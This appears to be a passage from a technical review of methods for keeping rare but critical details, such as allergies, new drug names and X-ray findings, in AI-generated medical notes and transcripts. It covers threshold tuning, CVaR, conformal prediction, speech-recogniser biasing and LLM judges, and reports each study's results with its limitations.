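The cost rule depends on $p$ being accurate. If the model gives the allergy a probability of 0.2 but the system samples at a temperature of 0.25, only about 0.4% of the samples will mention it. The scribe will then leave it out without asking, at an expected cost of 10 instead of 2. Preference training can sharpen the probabilities in the same way, and a user can't undo that by changing a setting.

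Some models give probabilities that are almost useless for weighting errors by harm. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B to predict the scores that reviewers gave to research papers. The model put nearly all the probability on one score, although models used in this way were right only about 24% of the time on one set of papers. When probabilities are this close to 0 and 1, weighting errors by harm nearly always selects the most probable output, however large the harms are.

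When probabilities are too extreme but still rank the cases correctly, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment. A hospital could take past consultations in which it knows whether the patient mentioned an allergy, try different thresholds and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. This requires enough examples of the rare event. If one consultation in 200 contains a doubtful allergy, a thousand consultations contain only about five.

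Elkan also advises developers to train on the data as they are and weight errors by their harm afterwards, because changing the balance of the training examples had little effect on the classifiers Elkan studied. With language models, keeping the weighting out of training also lets a hospital change how much an error counts without retraining the model.

### Tuned thresholds for X-ray reports

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, tested how much a tuned threshold changes the content of a medical report. They used two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and the smaller IU-Xray, and 13 configurations of report-writing models for each. Every configuration produced 32 reports per image at a temperature of 0.5. A program then checked which of 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung, each report described as present.

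A majority vote includes a finding if at least 17 of the 32 reports contain it. The researchers also tried all the other cutoffs on part of the data, kept the best one and tested it on the remaining images (1,432 from MIMIC-CXR and 446 from IU-Xray). They used the same cutoff for all 14 findings.

The best cutoff depends on the score. For a single finding, with $TP$ correct assertions, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ misses,

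$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 averages this score over the 14 findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all findings before computing the score, so common findings dominate. The table shows the average change from the majority vote.

| Cutoff tuned for | MIMIC-CXR, macro-F1 | MIMIC-CXR, micro-F1 | IU-Xray, macro-F1 | IU-Xray, micro-F1 |
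|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | +0.0644 | −0.0033 | +0.0553 | −0.1423 |
| Micro-F1 | +0.0471 | +0.0245 | +0.0125 | −0.0008 |

Tuning the cutoff for macro-F1 raised that score in all 13 configurations on both collections. On MIMIC-CXR, micro-F1 barely fell. On IU-Xray, it fell in 12 of the 13 configurations. The gain in macro-F1 there is also less impressive than it looks, because a useless rule that asserts all 14 findings for every patient scored at least as high as the tuned cutoff in seven of the 13 configurations.

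In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to estimate the probability of each finding from the image and the samples, and gave each finding its own threshold. Under their formula for macro-F1, the threshold is half the system's estimated F1 score on that finding. If the F1 is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, which amounts to treating a miss as four times as bad as a false assertion. If the F1 is close to zero, so is the threshold, and the system asserts the finding for almost everyone.

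This happened on IU-Xray, where every configuration had at least one finding with a threshold below one in a hundred million. The system asserted an average of 9.8 findings per image, compared with 1.1 when it had to choose a combination that appeared in one of the 32 reports. Only 3% to 9% of the added findings were correct. Macro-F1 therefore implicitly weights a miss according to how badly the system detects the finding, not how much harm the miss would do. Weights set by a radiologist would produce such thresholds only if the radiologist thought a miss was millions of times worse than a false alarm.

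For one configuration on MIMIC-CXR, a second model then wrote the report from the image and the list of chosen findings. It dropped 488 false findings but also 215 correct ones. Micro-F1 rose from 0.631 to 0.633, which hid the loss of correct findings. On IU-Xray, the reports kept 87% of the findings on the shorter lists tuned for micro-F1, but only 35% of those on the long lists tuned for macro-F1.

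On MIMIC-CXR, reports from the complete procedure still had a much higher macro-F1 (0.494) than those from greedy search (0.353) or minimum Bayes risk decoding with word overlap (0.373). Some of that gain comes from the probability models, which learned from labelled images. On IU-Xray, minimum Bayes risk decoding missed every case of five selected findings. Reports based on the lists tuned for micro-F1 had a micro-F1 of 0.358 on those five, so a lower threshold can recover minority content without too many false alarms.

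The labels don't include a finding's location or severity, and they combine "absent", "uncertain" and "not mentioned". Zhao and colleagues also warn that the share of reports that mention a finding is not the probability that the patient has it. No clinician judged whether the errors mattered.

### Judging an output by its worst outcomes

A note with a low average loss can still do severe harm in a rare case. Suppose a scribe has two candidate notes and draws ten samples of what the patient may have said. Note A leaves out an allergy that appears in one sample, so its loss is 50 for that sample and 0 for the other nine. Note B includes an instruction for the next doctor to go through all of the patient's allergies again, so its loss is 6 for every sample. The average loss is 5 for note A and 6 for note B, so the expected-cost rule selects note A.

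Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha=0.2$, only the worst two of the ten samples count. Note A's losses in those two are 50 and 0, an average of 25, while note B's average is still 6, so B is the better note. For a loss $L$, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L-\eta,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

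where $\eta$ acts as the cutoff between ordinary and bad outcomes. For note A the best cutoff is 0, which gives $5/0.2=25$. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. Note B is better for any $\alpha$ below 5/6.

In the allergy example, using CVaR has the same effect as raising the penalty for a missed allergy. If $p$ is no more than $\alpha$, the CVaR of leaving the allergy out is $50p/\alpha$, so at the 20% level the penalty is effectively five times as large. The scribe would then ask once $p$ exceeded 0.008 instead of 0.04. At $p=0.01$, 99 of every 100 questions would be about allergies the patient never mentioned.

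CVaR also requires many samples when $\alpha$ is small. The worst 5% of 32 samples is fewer than two, and if a dangerous possibility appears in none of the 32, CVaR misses it, just as the average does.

Developers can also use CVaR in training to improve a model's worst answers instead of its average ones. Earlier methods needed a separate model for each value of $\alpha$. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes $\alpha$ as an additional input. At each step, they drew prompts and values of $\alpha$ at random, sampled several answers, and adjusted the model using the formula above, adapted for rewards. A small second network predicted the cutoff $\eta$.

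They trained with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested four values in between. The main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters. In the task on harmful requests, the average reward for the worst 20% of answers was 8.54 with the adjustable model and 8.58 with a model trained for that level. An untrained model given the risk level in its prompt scored only 0.98, so prompting was a poor substitute for training.

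The adjustable setting may not have been necessary. On harmful requests, a model trained only for the worst 10% of answers did nearly as well at all four test levels. The setting seemed more useful for writing positive film reviews, where it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.90 at the 80% level, but those scores varied widely between training runs.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on harmfulness, toxicity and sentiment, not omissions. To use it to keep an allergy in a note, a developer would need a reward that falls sharply when the note leaves the allergy out. Like minimum risk training, the method would still help little if the model almost never generates the allergy.

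### Prediction sets and the worst-case rule

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability for each one. A developer builds the sets to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a developer has 99 recordings in which the correct drug name is known. The developer notes the probability that the recogniser gave to the correct name in each recording, then sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. If the tenth lowest is 0.25, the set for any new recording contains every name with a probability of at least 0.25. For the recording with "hydralazine" at 0.65 and "hydroxyzine" at 0.30, the set would contain both names.

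The guarantee assumes that the recordings are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The probability of the new recording's correct name is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It falls below the tenth lowest of the original 99 one time in ten, so the set contains the correct name nine times in ten. A newly launched drug such as "lorvastin" violates the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, rare names could account for most of the permitted 10% of failures.

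Given a set of possible answers, a system can find the most harm each action could do if any of those answers were correct, then take the action for which this harm is lowest. If the set contains both "allergy" and "no allergy", the greatest harm is 50 for leaving the allergy out, 5 for recording it and 2 for asking, so the scribe asks.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that this worst-case rule is best for a cautious decision maker who knows only how often the sets contain the correct answer. "Cautious" here means seeking the best result that can be counted on with probability $1-\alpha$, a measure known in finance as value at risk. They note that the expected-cost rule is best for someone who has reliable probabilities and wants the lowest average cost.

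The worst-case rule ignores how probable each answer in the set is. If the allergy has a probability of 0.9 and the set still includes "no allergy", the scribe asks, which carries a loss of 2, although recording the allergy would carry a loss of only 0.5 on average.

Value at risk also ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. Note A in the last example causes no loss in 90% of cases, so its value at risk at the 20% level is zero, which makes it look better than note B. The same would be true if the missed allergy caused a loss of 50,000 instead of 50. CVaR takes the size of the loss into account, so it is the safer measure for rare disasters.

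Daheim and Gurevych compared the worst-case rule with the expected-cost rule in two tasks where even experts disagree. In the first, a language model wrote 32 possible replies to a student who had made a math mistake. A separate classifier estimated which tutoring strategy was appropriate, such as asking a guiding question or giving the answer. The system scored how well each reply suited each strategy and chose one reply, which another model then rated.

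| Way of choosing a reply | Average rating | Preferred to a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.858 | – |
| Expected-cost rule | 0.892 | 54.3% |
| Worst-case rule | 0.809 | 39.3% |

The worst-case rule did worse than random sampling. The classifier was right only 47% of the time, so a set with 95% coverage had to include about three quarters of the strategies on average. More than half of the sets included generic replies and telling the student the answer. These strategies had the lowest scores, so the rule chose replies that suited them. Restricting the expected-cost rule to the same sets left its rating at 0.892, so the loss came from looking only at the worst case.

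In the second task, writing reviews of research papers, the worst-case rule was usually better than random sampling and occasionally the best of all. The expected-cost rule was more reliable and improved as the number of candidate reviews rose from 16 to 192, while the worst-case rule seemed to get worse. A scribe with a worst-case rule might similarly drift towards generic text, such as "Check all medication with the patient". This advice is never badly wrong, but the next doctor can't learn which drug the patient takes from a note full of it.

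Ambiguity also weakens the guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes one correct answer per case, but good teachers may choose different strategies and good doctors may write different notes. Where several people's answers were available, Daheim and Gurevych used a variant that calibrates on them. With a 90% target, this variant guarantees only 80% coverage, although it often reaches 90% in practice.

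### Summaries with guaranteed coverage

Researchers have applied the same idea to summaries. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, built summaries by removing unimportant sentences from a document. A language model scored the importance of every sentence, and the system kept those above a threshold. To set it, the researchers took 100 documents with the important sentences marked. For each document, they found the highest threshold that would still keep a share $\beta$ of those sentences. With $\alpha=0.2$, the system used the twentieth lowest of the 100 thresholds. If new documents are exchangeable with the original ones, then

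$$P(\text{the summary keeps at least a share }\beta\text{ of the important sentences})\ge1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if the importance scores are poor, but the summaries are then long. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.8$, the best model for scoring importance could remove only 37% of the sentences from company earnings calls, although people had marked just 10% as important. In conversations between doctors and patients, where an automated labeller had marked 81% of sentences as important, the most that any model could remove was 22%.

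The guarantee applies only to copied sentences. When Kuwahara and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the earnings-call summaries to read more smoothly, fewer summaries met the target. The rewritten versions still did much better than summaries from a model that was simply told to keep a given share of the important content, since only 55% to 70% of that model's summaries kept the requested share, against a target of 80%.

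A sentence counts as "important" if a person or program marked it that way. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and an administrator may want different details from the same hospital notes, and suggest calibrating separately for each.

*CARE* offers a similar guarantee for ordinary rewritten summaries. It leaves the summary unchanged and shows the clinician the source sentences that seem both important and missing. The developer sets the thresholds for "important" and "missing" together so that, on average, no more than 15% of the omissions in a document go unflagged. Setting only the importance threshold and then adding an untested check for missing content raised that share to between 19% and 50%.

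The system found about 90% of the omissions in five types of document, but often had to show the reader much of the source. For short radiology reports and consultation transcripts, it showed the clinician 26% to 29% of the source sentences. For long hospital records and scientific articles, it showed 62% to 72%, which is close to having the reader reread the whole source. The developer can reduce the reading by accepting more missed omissions. *CARE* recommends a strict limit on missed omissions for documents such as medication plans at discharge, and a looser one where somebody will check the source anyway.

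*OmitEHR* (2026) instead handles the trade-off with an adjustable review budget. It learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries. A system trained this way could give an allergy a low priority if doctors usually left allergies out of their summaries because the record listed them elsewhere.

Even a valid guarantee of this kind does not weight errors by harm. *CARE* counts every important sentence equally, so a missed penicillin allergy counts no more than a missed follow-up date. It lists weighting by severity as future work. Its limit also holds only on average, and between 56% and 94% of the long documents still had at least one omission that the system had not flagged.

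The guarantee also depends on who defines an omission. A language model labelled the omissions for calibration, and two clinicians then labelled a small sample of consultations. The system missed 7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's, which is above the 15% limit.

A small calibration set can make the ordinary conformal guarantee misleading. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the guarantee describes an average over many calibrations, whereas a hospital would probably calibrate once and use the system for months. They tested this on images of tissue samples, aiming for sets that contained the correct answer 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained it less than 85% of the time. With 200 images,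 none did.

Calibrating on 100 documents, as Kuwahara and colleagues did, also leaves some uncertainty. With an 80% target, the true rate after a single calibration would typically fall between 72% and 88%. *CARE* avoids most of this problem for omissions, because it allows only a 5% chance that the calibration set produces thresholds that exceed the limit.

A small trial suggests the flags help. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of summaries, about half of them with flags from *CARE*. Without flags, they noticed 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinician or the system caught 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. Clinicians themselves marked only 60.3% of the omissions with flags, and that increase could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by a similar amount with and without flags, so the clinicians may not have acted on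 everything the system showed them.

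## Supplying the rare words and checking that they survive

When a speech recogniser gives the name of a new drug, such as "lorvastin", almost no probability, the name is missing from all of its likely transcripts, so no rule for choosing among them can recover it. The name has to come from outside the model, such as from the patient's prescription list. A system can use such a list while transcribing, correcting the finished transcript, or checking the result.

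### A bonus for listed names

Contextual biasing makes a speech recogniser more likely to write words from a list that comes with the recording. One common form leaves the trained model alone and changes only the search:

1. The clinic supplies a list of likely names, such as the drugs the patient takes.
2. A program splits each name into tokens and stores the names in a prefix tree, where names that begin with the same tokens share a branch. "Lorvastin" might become "lor", "va", "st" and "in".
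3. During beam search, the program tracks where each partial transcript is in the tree. If the next token continues a listed name, the transcript's log-probability gets a bonus.
4. If the transcript leaves the branch before the end of the name, it loses the bonus again.
5. The search returns the transcript with the highest total.

In an invented example, suppose a bonus of 2.5 per token adds 10 to the log-probability of the four-token word "lorvastin". This multiplies its probability by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. If the recogniser gives "lovastatin" 0.97 and "lorvastin" 0.0001, the new drug's score rises to 2.2 and it ranks first.

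In another recording, a patient with the same list is glad that there will be "no more fasting" before blood tests. The recogniser gives "more fasting" a probability of 0.95 and "lorvastin" 0.00005. With the bonus, the drug scores 1.1, and the transcript reads "no lorvastin", although nobody mentioned the drug. The recogniser would have got both recordings right with any total bonus between about 9.2 and 9.8, but a developer has to set the bonus before knowing what people will say.

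The search must also keep the name long enough for its bonuses to add up. If "lor" has a probability of 0.0002, the first bonus raises it only to 0.0024, so greedy search would write "lo" and never reach the rest of the name. A wide enough beam would keep "lor". *TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving the bonus early can help beam search, while greedy search is safer if most of the bonus comes only after a whole token has matched.

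*Efficient Trie-based Biasing using K-step Prediction for Rare Word Recognition* (2025) gives a way to think about how large the bonus should be. A transcript's probability combines the case where the speaker said a listed word and the case where they did not. Biasing gives the first case more weight than the model learned in training, which is reasonable if being on the list makes a word more likely. A list of the patient's own prescriptions does make its words more likely, and a recogniser trained without examples of "lorvastin" may well underestimate that word's probability by a factor of thousands. A list of every drug on the market raises the probability of any one drug much less, so it justifies a much smaller bonus.

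Bataev and colleagues built their system for servers that transcribe many people at once. Each recording has its own tree, so one patient's drug list can't affect another patient's transcript. They tested the system on 15-second clips from company earnings calls, giving it a list of the names from each call. The F-score for those names, which drops when names are missed or wrongly inserted, rose from 64.9 to 83.0, and word error rate (WER) fell from 14.7% to 13.3%.

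### What happens as the list grows

Developers can also train a recogniser to read a list, or put the list in the prompt of a speech language model, which takes both audio and text as input. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared these approaches on 48 hours of YouTube speech. They extended Whisper in two ways, by letting it look up the most relevant list entry at each token and by adding the list's entries to its vocabulary. The other three systems got the list in their prompts. Each list contained the rare words in the recording plus up to 250 others that nobody said. The table shows the error rate on the rare words.

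| List | Whisper with lookup | Whisper with added vocabulary | Qwen3-ASR | Qwen3-Omni | VibeVoice-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 48.1% | 56.8% | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| Spoken words only | 16.9% | 5.7% | 24.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 10 unspoken words added | 17.1% | 5.8% | 20.8% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| 100 added | 17.2% | 6.2% | 41.3% | 20.9% | 21.4% |
| 250 added | 17.2% | 6.7% | 48.3% | 27.0% | 27.9% |

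Even the longest list was better than none, though the prompted models lost much of the benefit as the list grew. The extended versions of Whisper lost very little. But when Whisper with added vocabulary was given a list of 250 words that included none of the right ones, its error rate on rare words in earnings calls rose from 18.7% to 29.0%. Most of the extra errors this system made with longer lists were insertions.

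Huber and Waibel then shortened the lists by asking Qwen3-Omni whether each word occurred in the recording. On the earnings calls, this removed nearly all the words that weren't spoken, but also 54 of the 867 that were. VibeVoice's error rate with 250 extra words fell from 16.4% to 12.1%. The filter requires one model call per word.

A hospital with thousands of drug names would have to retrieve a short list for each recording, and that list may not include the right name. In *Think Before You Transcribe*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often the right name was included when a program searched for names that fit the sound. For English, lists of five names included 69.8% of the names spoken, lists of ten 79.6%, lists of twenty 86.7% and lists of fifty 92.4%. They then gave each recogniser the same 9,136 English and Chinese recordings with four kinds of list. The table shows the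 share of names each recogniser missed, with the retrieved column averaged over the four list sizes.

| Recogniser | No list | Spoken names only | Retrieved names | Unspoken names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 45.9% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 44.2% | 10.3% | 17.2% | 42.2% |
| CAST | 40.4% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 40.0% |

CAST, the researchers' own version of Qwen3-Omni, writes a short description of the recording before transcribing it, mentioning only the plausible names from the list. The miss rates without a list are far higher than in ordinary speech because Wang and colleagues chose real recordings in which a recogniser had already missed a name. A list of only wrong names harms some models much more than others. It left Qwen3-Omni's WER at 6.5% but raised Kimi-Audio's from 7.2% to 13.7%.

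Very long word lists in the prompt can also damage the rest of the transcript. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026), lengthening the list from 100 to 500 words raised a model's overall word error rate from 2.42% to 5.99% on clear speech and from 5.56% to 13.80% on harder speech.

For a doctor, the kind of error may matter more than the error rate. In an example from *Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026), a speaker said "Good morning Johan". Without a list, the recogniser wrote "Yoran". With a list, it wrote "Julien", the name of someone else on the call. A reader might query an odd spelling like "Yoran", but "Julien" looks fine. Similarly, biasing could turn a garbled drug name into the correct spelling of the wrong drug.

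*OWSM-Biasing* (2025) found that biasing a model with a list of 100 words reduced errors even on words absent from the training data. Current systems do very well on short lists. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that biases more strongly towards a small set of high-priority terms than towards a broader set. It recognised between 98.0% and 99.5% of the high-priority terms, depending on the category. These figures don't count names that the recogniser inserted when nobody had said them, though the report on the preceding version (*Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, 2026) describes training penalties for such insertions.

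Describing the context in a prompt may help less. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, retranscribed about ten hours of old interview tapes with and without the speakers' names, a biography and 34 local terms in the prompt. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the full prompt changed the word error rate (WER) by a median of +0.6 points, which was within the margin of error. Errors on the listed phrases fell slightly, but there were too few of them to affect WER.

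### Copying and forcing words in translation

A translator has one advantage over a recogniser, because the name or number is already there in the source text. A copying mechanism lets the model take a word directly from the source instead of generating it from its vocabulary:

$$p(w)=g\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w)+(1-g)\sum_{i:\,x_i=w}a_i$$

Here $g$ is the probability of generating rather than copying, and $a_i$ is the share of the model's attention on source word $x_i$. Suppose the probability of generating "lorvastin" from the vocabulary is 0.0001, $g$ is 0.4, and 90% of the attention is on "lorvastin" in the source. The name's probability is then $0.4(0.0001)+0.6(0.9)\approx0.54$. Copying works for numbers and for names with the same spelling in both languages. If the source is in Japanese and the output is in English, the system needs a glossary.

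Lexically constrained decoding requires the output to contain certain words, such as a glossary's translation of a drug name. If $c$ is the required phrase, the system looks for

$$\arg\max_{y\ \text{containing}\ c}\;p(y\mid x)$$

Ordinary beam search would soon discard an output with an improbable required word, so grid beam search keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens produced so far. It accepts only outputs that contain all the required tokens.

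The constraint guarantees that the word appears, but the sentence containing it can still be wrong. Suppose a referral letter records a penicillin allergy, and the model assigns probability 0.40 to "no known allergies", 0.02 to "no penicillin allergy" and 0.01 to "penicillin allergy". Requiring "penicillin" rules out the most probable output, so the search returns "no penicillin allergy". This is at least as dangerous as the original error and looks more reliable because it names the drug. Requiring a longer phrase helps only partly, since "not allergic to penicillin" still contains "allergic to penicillin".

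Words forced into the output can also end up in the wrong places. The output could read "stop hydroxyzine and start hydralazine" instead of "stop hydralazine and start hydroxyzine", or it could swap the doses of two drugs. A program that only checks that the names and numbers are present would miss both errors. It would also have to check which dose belongs to which drug, and whether the doctor is starting or stopping each one.

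### Correcting a transcript with medical knowledge

A language model can also repair the transcript afterwards. *MedSpeak* (Song, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model a graph of medical terms. Some links record medical relations, such as which test detects which infection, and others join words that sound alike, such as "hypoplasia" and "hyperplasia". The model, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, receives the transcript of a spoken exam question, the written answer options and the relevant part of the graph. It then writes a corrected transcript and picks an answer.

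WER fell from 7.72% to 2.99%. Most of that drop came from the fine-tuning, since the same method without the graph reached 3.58%. The task was also easier than dictation, because the voice was synthetic and the answer options could reveal the topic and sometimes the term that the recogniser had garbled. The training questions came from the same three collections as the test questions, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers kept the two apart.

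In *MedAstra*, Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2026) try to avoid relying on a transcript in the first step. Their system turns a spoken question into a vector and retrieves medical passages with similar vectors, so a wrongly transcribed drug name cannot misdirect that search. On a test of easily confused medical terms, they report that the plain transcript preserved 58.9% of rare terms, MedSpeak's correction 71.6% and MedAstra 81.9%.

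These percentages are weak evidence. Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of which terms counted as rare or how many there were. They also found that MedAstra's word corrector, with its default settings, can't replace anything. It replaces a word only if a candidate scores above 0.75. A candidate gets up to 0.55 for sounding like the original word, plus 0.35 divided by one plus the number of changed letters. A different word has at least one changed letter, so it can score at most $0.55+0.35/2=0.725$ unless the system also has data on related meanings. The gain must have come from other settings or other parts of the system.

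Medical knowledge has a more basic limit. Although a graph can show that "hydroxyzine" and "hydralazine" are both real drugs that sound alike, it can't show which one the doctor said unless the rest of the consultation makes one implausible.

A correcting model can also introduce errors. In *AI_LectureNote*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow that rewrites transcripts of Korean medical lectures so that English terms appear in English spelling. The share of terms in English rose from 39% to 71% with one recogniser and from 26% to 65% with another. But among 101 sentences that depended on a direction or a negation, the number with that element wrong or missing rose from 7 to 11 with the first recogniser and from 11 to 13 with the second. In one case, the rewriting changed the prevention of hypokalaemia (low potassium) to the prevention of hyperkalaemia (high potassium). It also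 added ibuprofen to a passage that had not mentioned it.

The study covers four lectures, and one of the researchers labelled all the errors, so the increases may be due to chance. The rewriting also fixed some mistakes, including "Annihilation" for "Inhalation", and it did not always favour common words. It changed "hypercalcemia" to the less common "hypercalciuria". Better evidence that models favour familiar words comes from the copying experiments of McCoy and colleagues and from the document readers that "corrected" deliberately scrambled words. A correcting model with the same tendency would replace even a correctly recognised "lorvastin" with "lovastatin". It would be safer to let the model change only words that sound like an entry on the patient's list, and to show the clinician each change.

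### Why automated judges miss omissions

Many developers have a second language model, known as a judge, compare each note with the transcript and report problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also audited three commercial scribes, tested whether judges notice missing facts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They prepared notes that contained every fact on a checked list, then made copies with one error each. They removed a fact in 293 copies and added or altered one in 202.

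They tried eight judge designs, which differed in whether the prompt asked about missing content, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each pair, they checked whether the judge scored the flawed note below the clean version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

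In practice, a judge has only one note, with no error-free version to compare it with. The two designs that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Neither rewording the prompt nor having a program optimise it produced a usable judge. The researchers' explanation is that a judge can check an invented drug against the transcript, whereas a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note to check.

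### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the question "is anything missing?" into a series of questions about particular facts:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes duplicate or unsupported facts and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. A further call takes a second look at the facts it called absent.
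4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent, and names that fact.

A simpler version that only lists the facts and marks each one present or absent reached 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best ordinary judge on the same notes. An ordinary judge that was given a list of facts but still asked for a single score reached only 0.63, so most of the gain came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

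The rule for flagging a note also matters. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's average, so on this measure complete notes contained 95.3% of their facts and flawed ones still contained 92.9%. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

The researchers also tested a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them before giving a score. This prompt worked only when the model had room to reason. The table compares the methods on all the constructed notes and on 261 real scribe notes from the earlier audit.

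| Method | Constructed notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents per note and the fact-by-fact check 45 cents. For the extra money, the check identifies which fact is missing. With the single prompt, the clinician gets only a low score and has to reread the note against the transcript.

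Both methods still missed most omissions in the constructed notes, and their false alarms rose seven- or eightfold on real notes. In the audit, about 15% of notes had a verified omission. At that rate, 154 of every thousand notes would have one. The fact-by-fact check would flag about 80 of those and 190 of the rest, so only three flags in ten would be on a note with a known omission. Some of the other flags would probably be right too, because the audit's panel was strict about what counted as an omission. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for real notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the rest. It caught about as many as the ordinary judge did, with half the false alarms.

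The fact-by-fact check flagged none of the 57 notes that had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere, and the single prompt flagged four. Such a loss is often less serious, but a doctor who reads only the allergy section would miss an allergy that appears only in the treatment plan.

Counting how many of the transcript's facts a note contains is also a poor way to find invented content, because a note with an invented drug can still contain every fact. This count scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, so a developer would need an ordinary judge as well.

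All of these judges treat the transcript as correct. If the recogniser has written "lovastatin" for "lorvastin", the list of facts will repeat the error, and a note with the wrong drug will pass. A comparison with the patient's prescriptions could reveal the error if they already include lorvastin. A mismatch could also mean that the doctor has just changed the prescription, so the system should ask the doctor rather than replace the name itself.
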